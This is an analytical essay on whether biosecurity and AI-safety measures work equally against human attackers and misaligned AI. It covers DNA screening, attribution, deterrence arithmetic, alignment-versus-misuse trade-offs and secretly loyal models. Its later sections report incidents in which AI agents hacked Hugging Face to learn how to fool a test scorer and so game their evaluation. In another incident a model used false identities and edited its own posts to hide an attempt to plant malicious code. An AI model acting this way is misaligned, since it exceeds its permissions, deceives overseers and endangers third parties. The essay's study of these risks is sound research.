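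Some attackers have nothing to hide. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He was one of the country's leading anthrax experts and worked at its main biodefence laboratory, so his credentials would have satisfied almost any supplier. (He died before a trial, and Moulange notes that nobody has shown his guilt with total confidence.)

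Customer checks could be either stronger or weaker against an AI, which has no passport or employer. If a company sells only to a verified person who takes responsibility for the order, an AI acting alone can't buy anything in its own name. It would have to steal an identity or persuade somebody to order for it. Moulange worries that AI systems might manipulate leading biologists, and he points out that many scientists in the Soviet weapons programme believed they were working on vaccines. A scientist deceived by an AI or a government would pass the customer check with a real name, a real employer and a sincere purpose.

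The claim that DNA screening works against AI as well as terrorists is fair for the sequence check but doubtful for the customer check. If AI tools make dangerous sequences harder to recognise, companies will probably have to rely more on the customer check, which would make screening as a whole less origin-neutral.

### Tracing an attack to its source

Attribution means finding out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say that investigators need early samples, a clear picture of how the disease emerged and spread, and reference data for comparison. Genetic engineering leaves traces because laboratories favour certain standard pieces of DNA and certain ways of joining them, and AI systems can learn to recognise these.

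In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system named the correct laboratory of origin for 81.9% of a set of engineered plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use routinely. Real investigations would be harder because such a system can name only laboratories whose work it has learned from. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from public collections, and a secret weapons programme presumably wouldn't contribute samples.

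Past investigations have been slow. The FBI took about seven years to attribute the anthrax letters, and experts still dispute the origin of COVID-19 more than six years after it appeared. During the pandemic, American intelligence agencies disagreed in public, which Moulange thinks made decisive action harder.

An AI attacker would add another step to attribution. Suppose a misaligned AI designed a pathogen and tricked a laboratory into making it. Traces in the DNA might lead investigators to the laboratory, whose staff could truthfully deny planning any harm. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want better tools for recognising pathogens that AI systems designed. But even if investigators identified which model designed the pathogen, they would still need to know whether a user had asked for it or the model had acted on its own. The developer's records might be more useful for that than the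 DNA.

### Who has reason to fear retaliation

Attribution is supposed to discourage attacks as well as explain them. A simple model shows why this works better on some attackers than others. Suppose an attacker goes ahead only if:

chance of success × gain > chance of punishment × loss from punishment + cost of trying

A hypothetical attack has a 50% chance of success, a gain of 100 if it succeeds and a cost of 10, so the expected gain before the cost is 50. A government that would lose 500 if it were identified and punished will attack only if it puts the chance of punishment below 8%, the point at which the expected punishment of 40 plus the cost of 10 equals the expected gain. Raising that chance from 5% to 20% would therefore deter it. A lone attacker who expects to die has nothing more to lose from punishment, and would attack even if identification were certain because the expected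 gain still exceeds the cost.

Real attackers don't always fit neatly into categories. Some terrorists hope to survive, and some governments may believe they can deny involvement. Still, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues similarly argue that threats of punishment are weaker when the attack is covert, when the attacker belongs to no state, or when a government is willing to take large risks. They also note that the states most capable of using biological weapons have mostly chosen not to, because of the condemnation they would face or the danger to their own people.

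RAND built its nine-part plan against AI-assisted biological weapons around this difference. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND's analysts sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state nearly as advanced as the United States. They found that restricting information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme can mostly get around these restrictions and has to be deterred. Ideologically driven groups are easier to disrupt and harder to deter.

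RAND therefore recommends combining measures that restrict information and materials, look for warning signs and deter attacks. For instance, AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies could pool suspicious signs that mean little separately. The plan covers only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and focuses mostly on preventing a release. Some of its measures would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. The plan's lead author, Steph Guerra, argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) for building these measures before AI-assisted weapons become undeniably advanced.

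Some deterrence works even if the attacker is never identified. Axios reports that RAND also counts public-health preparedness as a deterrent, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues build their strategy around it. If a country can detect an outbreak early, limit the damage and recover quickly, an attack achieves less. Suppose that, in the invented example, preparation cuts the chance of success from 50% to 5%. The expected gain falls to 5, which is less than the cost of trying, so neither the government nor the lone attacker has reason to go ahead. But this assumes that attackers know about the defences and would regard a contained outbreak as a failure. The Harvard report itself describes how a toxin released in a crowded place might kill few people and still cause lasting panic, which could be all that some attackers want.

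### What could deter an AI system

Moulange told Wiblin that better defences make an attack less attractive to any threat actor, "whether human or AI", much as Buterin had argued. This would work on an AI that expected to fail, even if it felt no fear. Wiblin thought better defences might also make an AI less interested in going rogue, provided that AI improves gradually enough for human defences to remain relevant.

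A developer could punish a misaligned model by deleting or retraining it, and a model with long-term aims might prefer to avoid that. But the threat deters an attack only if the punishment depends on the attack. If the developer would retrain any misaligned model it discovered, whether or not the model had attacked anyone, holding back would protect the model only until the developer discovered it was misaligned.

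That could still be worth a lot to the AI, because a failed attack might reveal its aims. A successful takeover might leave nobody able to retaliate, even if people understood exactly what had happened. In the earlier model, suppose that the AI is punished if and only if its attack fails. With the same invented gain, loss and cost, it would attack only if its chance of success were above 85%, where 100 × 85% equals 500 × 15% + 10. Attribution gives the AI a reason to wait, but it may attack later if its chances improve. Defences that keep its chance of success low could matter more than attribution.

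RAND's trade-off may therefore not hold for AI. A model with access to a company's laboratories might be as hard to block as a state and as hard to punish as a terrorist who expects to die. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues sort threats into governments, organised groups, skilled individuals and people who cause accidents. None of these is an AI acting on its own, so a planner who worked through the four categories could easily miss an attacker that is hard both to block and to punish.

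### One category for every outbreak

The 2022 US National Biodefense Strategy puts natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks into one category. This "all-hazards" approach is broader than treating human and AI attackers as a single adversary, because it includes outbreaks that nobody caused on purpose. Nabi thinks the all-hazards approach made sense when biological weapons and natural diseases were subject to similar evolutionary limits. Now that people can use AI to design pathogens, he argues, it hides failures in detection, medical treatment and attribution.

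Nabi says that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spends over $500 million on a system that looks for variants of known pathogens in samples from patients. He thinks it could not detect a designed pathogen unlike any known one, and he would rather monitor DNA orders and sales of laboratory equipment. The strategy aims for tests within 30 days, repurposed drugs within 90 and vaccines within 100. He objects that these targets assume nobody has designed the pathogen to resist such measures. He also says the strategy doesn't discuss how to identify an attacker, which natural outbreaks don't require, although it acknowledges weapons programmes in several countries.

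This is a reasonable worry, since a broad category can hide a weakness in one part of it. Nabi's budget figures are less convincing. He compares about $20 billion for pandemic preparedness in the 2024 fiscal year with $735 million for the CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme, which he calls less than 3% of the total, though it is about 3.7%. More importantly, that programme helps state and local health departments prepare for many kinds of emergency, so its share of the budget is a poor measure of how seriously the government takes deliberate attacks.

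Nabi also contrasts the $20 billion with a proposed 35% cut to the federal centre that tests advanced AI models for biological risks. The percentage does not show how much money is involved. He endorses a recommendation of at least $8–10 million a year for this kind of work, and $10 million is 0.05% of $20 billion. The government could spend that much without noticeably reducing its preparations for natural pandemics. The small amount makes the spending easier to justify, but it weakens his claim that pandemic programmes crowd it out.

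His complaint about organisation also contains some tension. He says that fifteen agencies share responsibility, with the health department leading on pandemics, the Defense Department on weapons and the Agriculture Department on crops and livestock, which is already a division by type of threat. He proposes reorganising some agencies' powers, improving DNA screening, testing biological AI tools before release and funding that testing. The government could do all of this and keep an all-hazards strategy.

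### The case for shared capabilities

When an outbreak begins, doctors usually don't know whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate. They need tests, protective equipment and hospital beds long before investigators know the cause. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, argues for a range of tools against biological threats regardless of their source. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) adds that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability while AI is expanding what biologists can do. An accident with an engineered pathogen would fit poorly into a strategy split between natural pandemics and weapons, because the pathogen could be as unfamiliar as a weapon but there would be no attacker to deter.

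The scale of natural outbreaks is another reason for shared spending. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite at least 7 million reported deaths from COVID-19 and about $13.8 trillion in lost economic output. Past attacks have been far smaller, but they are a weak guide to what an engineered pathogen could do.

Even attribution, which Nabi argues suffers under the shared approach, depends on ordinary public health. Investigators can't recognise an unusual outbreak unless they know what a usual one looks like. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion tied to grants that support disease monitoring and laboratories. A court ordered the money restored in the 23 states that sued and the District of Columbia. According to the Harvard report, the cuts substantially reduced the data that attribution relies on. Taking more money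 from disease monitoring to pay for forensic work could therefore make attribution worse.

Nabi is right that a health system won't produce good attribution by itself. Investigators need a record of who has handled each sample, and data in a form that police and intelligence agencies can use. Police may want to keep samples as evidence when health officials want to share them to develop treatments. The government has a protocol that brings health, security and defence officials together as soon as a new outbreak appears, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say no single authority oversees it.

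The detection gap Nabi describes comes from searching mainly for known families of pathogen. The shared approach could close much of it through routine sequencing of wastewater.

Kaelber's argument about treatment is harder to answer. If near-term attackers mostly modify known viruses, as he expects, preparing for natural pandemics will help for now, but perhaps not for long. In March 2025 the US National Academies concluded that AI tools could not yet design self-replicating pathogens from scratch. That September, scientists reported working viruses with AI-designed genomes, one 7% different from anything known in nature. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and designing a human pathogen may be much harder. Vaccines against whole families of virus, some already in late-stage trials, could help against natural strains and many engineered ones, though perhaps not against a virus outside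 every known family.

The all-hazards category therefore suits the response to an outbreak much better than its prevention. Hospitals can treat patients without knowing where a virus came from, but DNA screening and threats of retaliation cannot stop a virus from spreading from wild animals to people.

### Biosecurity as a category of measures

People also categorise safety measures, which can change how robust the measures look. The written summary of Wiblin's interview with Moulange divides the response to AI-enabled biological threats into controls on access to AI, safeguards within AI models, and "defensive acceleration", which includes DNA screening, attribution, vaccines and protective equipment. It calls this last category the most robust. "Robust" here seems to mean that the defences should still work when safeguards on AI models fail. That is a sensible point, but readers could easily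 conclude that each measure works against every kind of attacker.

The invented figures below illustrate the problem. Each number is the share of expected loss removed, and the threshold for counting a measure as helpful is again 10%. When several measures operate together, each removes its share of the loss the others leave.

| Measure | Lone attacker | Government | Misaligned AI without a laboratory | Natural outbreak | Threats helped |
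|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Masks and filters | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 4 of 4 |
| DNA screening | 30% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 2 of 4 |
| Attribution and retaliation | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 1 of 4 |
| All three as "biosecurity" | 58% | 58% | 52% | 40% | 4 of 4 |
| Screening and attribution only | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 3 of 4 |

The measures grouped under "biosecurity" together help against all four threats, but so do masks and filters alone. A government that accepted that biosecurity was robust and then spent its whole budget on attribution would be protected against only one of the four, because the broad protection comes from masks and filters.

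A combination of measures can still be broader than any of its parts. In the table, screening and attribution together help against all three attackers, although neither does so alone. RAND's argument for several layers relies on this. It supports paying for the whole set, but gives little indication of how useful any one layer would be without the others.

Grouping can also make a measure look too narrow. The Frontier Model Forum lists DNA screening as a safeguard against misuse, next to staff vetting and export controls, which are aimed at people and governments. Scharfman and Strahle sort defences by whether they delay, detect, withstand or combat a threat, regardless of who or what is behind it. A planner worried about misaligned AI who read only the Forum's list might overlook DNA screening, just as they might overlook early detection when reading Google DeepMind's plan.

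## Alignment techniques that may increase misuse

Alignment research may lower one risk while raising another, unlike DNA screening, which doesn't affect the risk of a natural outbreak. An AI that reliably does what people want is less likely to pursue aims of its own, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. If so, a category that combines the two risks will show only the net effect.

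In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse. Their argument is about AGI, which they define as AI agents that do virtually all intellectual work much better than people. They assume that such an agent could dominate humanity, either for its own ends or for whoever controlled it.

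### Takeover by an AI or by its owners

The usual argument for fearing misaligned AGI is that power and resources help with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that this argument is credible, and they reply to two objections. One is that extreme power might be little better than moderate power for most goals, and hard to obtain. They reply that obtaining it would be easy for a vastly superior AI, and that more power always helps with a goal that has no limits, such as maximising pleasure. The other is that an AI might act on many separate habits learned in training and have no overall goal. They reply that AGI would probably be able to plan, and that a planner would notice how useful power is.

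Aligned AGI is dangerous because of the people who control it. Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a fully aligned AGI would, by definition, try to do whatever its operators wanted, which could give them far more power than any existing technology. A would-be dictator couldn't carry out a long plan with an AI that ignored orders, so this kind of misuse seems to require alignment. Developers would then have to choose between risking a catastrophe from misaligned AGI and risking one from the misuse of aligned AGI.

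Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this choice is avoidable in principle. Their first reason is that alignment needs a target, the group whose goals the AI shares. An AI aligned to one company's leaders might harm everyone else, but a target that includes everyone whose interests matter morally leaves nobody out. This removes the contradiction in theory, though people's goals conflict and somebody would still have to decide how the AI should weigh them.

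Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to help someone else seize it. An AI might also carry out one catastrophic order successfully and still be liable to turn against its owners later.

A third possibility depends on whether the AI's goals change when people's goals do. A statically aligned AI keeps the goals people have now, while a dynamically aligned AI updates its goals as theirs change. Static alignment makes long, adaptable schemes harder for a malicious owner, but the AI may become misaligned as people change their minds. Dynamic alignment avoids that problem but makes more sophisticated misuse possible. The conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse therefore isn't inevitable, but some ways of avoiding it bring back part of the misalignment risk.

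### What current techniques do

The table sets out how Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assess several techniques.

| Technique | What it does | Possible effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Trains a model towards answers that people, or another AI, prefer | Makes the model more useful to malicious users, and lets developers retrain it for harmful aims |
| Representation engineering | Strengthens or weakens patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty | Can increase dishonesty or power-seeking as well as reduce them |
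| Corrigibility | Keeps the AI open to correction by people | Lets whoever controls the AI redirect it |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile | No equally direct way to increase misuse, and may prevent some |
| AI control | Limits the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | May reduce misuse, especially with information about who is using the model |

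Feedback training usually aims to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model better at answering dangerous questions, while harmlessness is meant to stop it from answering them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be far less dangerous, even if it had never been trained to refuse. They add that users keep finding prompts that get around refusals, and that a small amount of further training can overwrite the training behind those refusals.

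The techniques also differ in who can exploit them. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it with a prompt. Feedback training requires at least permission to fine-tune the model, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity, which normally only the developer has. Outsiders gain all of these options if the weights are published or stolen.

None of this measures how much misuse increases, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. Their basic comparison is between an aligned model and one with no alignment training, which is a poor guide to the effect of new research because current models already follow instructions well. A terrorist who wants help with one technical problem may gain little from better ways to stop models from pursuing hidden aims. Coup plotters might gain much more, because they would have to trust AI systems to act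 for months without turning on them.

### Aligned to whom?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin with a common definition of an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. This definition is ambiguous when a user asks for a weapon and the designers have forbidden it, because a refusal would be aligned with the designers but not with the user. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) has the same ambiguity, since it defines misalignment as a departure from what developers "and/or" deployers intended.

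| The AI is aligned to | A malicious user asks for help | A malicious company leader asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Its user | It helps | It helps |
| Its developer | It refuses if the developer has forbidden this | It helps if the leader speaks for the company |
| A set of values that rules out the harm | It refuses | It refuses, unless the leader retrains it |

Alignment conflicts most with preventing misuse if it means obedience to the user. If it means obedience to the developer, training a model to refuse harmful requests is part of alignment, and better alignment should reduce misuse by customers. By Shah and colleagues' definitions, a model that knowingly helps a terrorist against its developer's wishes is arguably both misaligned and misused, although their plan lists refusal training as a measure against misuse. But obedience to the developer does not protect against misuse by the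 developer's own leaders.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to have. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even Anthropic. It argues that past coups needed soldiers and officials who were willing to follow orders, and that AI could make those people unnecessary, so Claude should act as one of the "many hands" that might refuse.

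The same document asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to an order or decline to take part in something abhorrent, but it should not use lies, sabotage or escape attempts to stop Anthropic from retraining it or shutting it down. This protects people if Claude's values are wrong, but it could also help anyone who takes over the official training process. Askell and colleagues say that Claude does not owe this cooperation to people who steal the model or to staff who bypass that process, but a model may not be able to tell when this has happened. An AI that successfully resisted all retraining would be harder for a dictator to capture, but it would also be much harder to correct if its training had gone wrong.

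According to a critique in Lawfare, treating Claude as a good person obscures that the real power lies with the company that builds, configures and sells access to it. This is a fair objection to relying on the model's character alone. Anthropic also has specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution, so a refusal by the public version doesn't show that every version would refuse.

Choosing better values also doesn't ensure that a model will follow them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) makes this point about proposals to align AI with the law. It cites experiments by Anthropic in which models given harmless business goals blackmailed executives and leaked confidential information. If a model can break its instructions for strategic reasons, it might break the law for the same reasons. The choice of values can reduce the conflict between alignment and preventing misuse, but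 developers still need techniques that reliably instil those values.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments and AI companies can also use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. Training on written principles is especially easy to repurpose because a developer can change the principles without collecting new human judgements. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's internet regulator makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Refusal training can therefore help a government suppress information as well as prevent misuse by customers.

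Aligning a particular model to good values may therefore make it safer in both respects, and the argument about obedience doesn't show otherwise. Publishing a better alignment method is different, because other people will choose what models are aligned to. Ball and Hackemann still think alignment research is necessary.

### AI-enabled coups

In their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. The danger they describe comes largely from AI systems that are loyal to a few people, such as a head of state or company executive, and that replace the many others who might refuse an illegal order. Research that made AI more obedient to the head of an organisation would make a coup easier, whereas training AI to obey the law or a wider set of institutions could make one harder.

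One commenter on the report thought that a human coup might also help misaligned AI. The plotters would have to trust AI with the means to seize power, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it. After taking over a country, a misaligned AI might keep power instead of handing it back to the plotters. Handing it back would be evidence that alignment was working. Better alignment would make that more likely, but this is an improvement only for people who prefer a human dictatorship to rule by a misaligned AI.

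### Hidden loyalties

The plotters might not need to command the AI openly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe hidden loyalties, in which someone secretly trains a model to serve a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes these from loyalties that a developer states in public documents. Public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with stated loyalties, but they can't do much about secret ones.

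Tampering with a model so that it secretly serves the attacker fits the definitions of both misuse and misalignment. It is misuse because a person intends the harm and uses AI to cause it, and misalignment because the model pursues an aim that its users and most of its developers never intended. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list governments, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as possible attackers. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* adds that some of these could work together. If a misaligned AI secretly trained its successor to serve it, there might be no human culprit.

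It can be hard to tell accidental misalignment from a hidden loyalty. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said that nobody had intended this and that it arose because the model knew who had made it. On that account it was a minor case of misalignment, but the same behaviour would have been a hidden loyalty if somebody had deliberately trained it in and kept quiet about it.

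Experiments suggest that narrow hidden loyalties are already feasible. The same agenda describes how Lamerton and Roger trained versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour a chosen party under specific conditions. With realistic levels of access, auditors who could only question the models and observe their answers failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. It is still unknown whether anyone can create a broader loyalty, in which the model itself judges when and how to act.

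Better alignment techniques could make hidden loyalties more dangerous. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026), Banerjee points out that an attacker needs training to produce the intended aim. A model trained to favour North Korea's leader on a few topics might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, and people would notice. More precise training methods would help the attacker avoid this. If legitimate training continued afterwards, the attacker would also need the model to resist correction, perhaps by pretending to have lost the loyalty. A model that did this would behave much as people fear a misaligned AI would.

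Yet Banerjee thinks hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, because there is a person behind them. Investigators could test for loyalty to about 25 especially worrying people, or to between 500 and 2,000 if they included everyone with suitable access inside AI companies. They could search for suspicious instructions from people to AI researchers, and stop any culprit they caught from trying again. They could also have models from several companies check each other, since one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all.

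These are good reasons to ask where a hidden aim came from, even when its origin wouldn't change its effects. But some of the advantages are fragile. A government is much harder to exclude than an employee, and cross-checking fails if one company gets far ahead of the rest, which Banerjee considers more likely than not.

"Alignment work" is as mixed a category as "biosecurity". It includes better methods of instilling goals in a model, which could help an attacker. It also includes better methods of auditing a model for hidden goals, which would mostly help investigators and may help against both misalignment and misuse.

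### What the merged category hides

The earlier worked example assumed that alignment work had no effect on human attackers. Suppose instead that it increases the expected loss from each human-attacker scenario by 10%, while removing 50% from each misaligned-AI scenario. It then adds 3 points of loss from human attackers with pathogens and 2 from those with cyberattacks. It still removes 5 points from each misaligned-AI scenario, so the total reduction falls from 10 points to 5. Structural harm doesn't change. A minus sign in the table means that the expected loss increases.

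| Division | Category and weight | Points removed | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Attackers merged | All attackers, 70 | 5 | 7.1% |
| By origin | Human attackers, 50 | −5 | −10% |
| | Misaligned AI, 20 | 10 | 50% |
| By means | Pathogens, 40 | 2 | 5% |
| | Cyberattacks, 30 | 3 | 10% |

The merged category shows a benefit of 7.1%, too small to count as helping at the 10% threshold. Dividing attackers by origin, human or AI, shows a large gain in one category and a loss in the other. Dividing them by means hides the loss again, because each category mixes human and AI attackers. Adding categories reveals a conflict only if the division separates the scenarios that improve from those that get worse.

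A decision-maker who trusts the weights, and can only accept or reject the work as it stands, needs only the total effect. It is positive here, so the work is worth doing if the cost is acceptable. The split matters when people disagree about the weights, because they could agree about what the research does and still disagree about whether to fund it. With these percentages, alignment work reduces total harm only if the weight on human attackers is less than five times the weight on misaligned AI. In the example it is two and a half times. Somebody who gave human attackers 60 points and misaligned AI 6 would expect the work to add 6 points of loss and remove 3.

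The split also matters if the decision-maker can add another measure. Suppose better checks on users would remove 20% of whatever loss human attackers cause. Without alignment work, the checks remove 10 of the 50 points. With it, that loss rises to 55 points and the checks remove 11. The two measures together remove 16 points, compared with 5 for alignment work alone. The merged score would show that alignment work was mildly useful, but not that it made checks on users more valuable.

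### Measures to limit the conflict

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for "uniform improvements", which reduce the risk of catastrophe from either misuse or takeover without increasing the risk from the other. Their candidates are mostly policies: slowing races between developers, requiring outside experts to assess models before release, clarifying who is liable for harm and checking customers' identities. They argue that even if one of these proved very effective against misuse, there would be no clear reason to expect it to increase the risk of takeover. This is plausible, but a measure can qualify just by having very little effect on one of the risks. Identity checks, for example, might stop a terrorist but have no effect on a misaligned AI or the company's own leaders.

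They are less sure about publishing model weights, which could increase misuse by some people and reduce it by others. Publishing them also makes it harder to keep every copy aligned, but it helps independent safety researchers.

On the technical side, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour more work on robustness and AI control, and a programme they call "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone precise control over an AI's behaviour. Companies may have little interest in this programme, because precise control also makes AI useful to paying customers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want safety tests to cover misuse by developers and by people who have stolen a model, as well as by ordinary users.

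Finally, they want papers on alignment techniques to include a short assessment of how irresponsible or malicious people could use them. Research on hidden loyalties already raises this problem. When a reader of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* called the work very "dual use", one of its authors agreed and suggested that researchers could publish what they learned from studying disloyal models without explaining how they had made the models. That would keep the method from attackers but make the results harder for other researchers to check.

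## Cyberattacks by people using AI and by AI agents acting unasked

In biology, comparisons between human and AI attackers have to rely heavily on invented figures, because no misaligned AI has ever released a pathogen. Computer security has a few real cases. In 2025 hackers had an AI model do most of the work in a spying campaign. In July 2026 AI agents broke into one company and tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, though nobody had asked them to do either. The methods used in these attacks were similar enough to allow a rough check on whether a defence works equally well when a person starts the attack and when an AI does.

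### A spying campaign run by people

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its model Claude to break into organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

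Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Its human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operators had deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for. They had to check its results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

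Anthropic is clearly right to call this misuse, even though Claude did most of the work. Claude's part looks more like what Google DeepMind calls a "mistake", because it apparently didn't recognise what it was helping with. A model better at detecting deception might have refused.

Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and informed the authorities. It names no outside investigator and doesn't say how the authorities classified the case, so the public classification is Anthropic's own.

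### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and others on an unusually persistent research model that it never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software service. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry carried out at OpenAI's invitation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

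To pass, each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof that it had exploited a particular flaw. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the data without exploiting anything, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained the data.

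Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

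OpenAI initially called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). By late August it was describing the agents' actions as misaligned and the incident as a "warning shot". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Wijk and colleagues also treat it as a misalignment incident.

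Misalignment is the best fit, because many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, and the group continued anyway. Others decided that it was unethical and refused to take part. However, OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders can't tell how clearly it had told them to stay within bounds.

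People at OpenAI also made mistakes. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. When the agents' activity caused an outage a week later, the security team took the affected service offline and repaired it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new way to exchange messages.

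In its technical report, OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety and security incidents. This may partly explain the slow response. The security team treated the early signs as a software fault, and the leaders in charge did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Somebody who had classified the same events as misalignment might have expected the agents to look for another route, and kept the tests switched off. This explanation is tentative because OpenAI is still reviewing how it handled the warnings.

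In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). This allegation is compatible with the label of misalignment, because the agents could have pursued an aim that nobody gave them and OpenAI could still have been careless in letting them do so.

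### The UK government's test

Later in July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave seven models hacking challenges in simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

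Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These percentages don't reliably indicate how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warned that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

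AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. In some runs, an error in AISI's task description led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the error explains only part of what happened.

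AISI describes the incident as unintended action beyond the agents' permissions, in contrast to deliberate misuse. Anthropic first treated it as a reason to discuss how to test capable agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The company was much harsher about its own model in October, when *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

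In its first account, AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. If the model thought they were part of a simulation, "mistake" might be the better label. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This makes misalignment a more plausible explanation than a mistake about whether the people were real.

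Four other incidents that Anthropic disclosed are closer to mistakes. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks a real system while believing it is in a simulation is wrong about the facts and may have no unintended aim.

No outsider had classified the UK incident when AISI first reported it. AISI, itself a public authority, ran the test and investigated the incident, though it planned to have METR conduct an independent review. GitHub, the website where the agent tried to plant its code, confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service.

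### Was there structural pressure?

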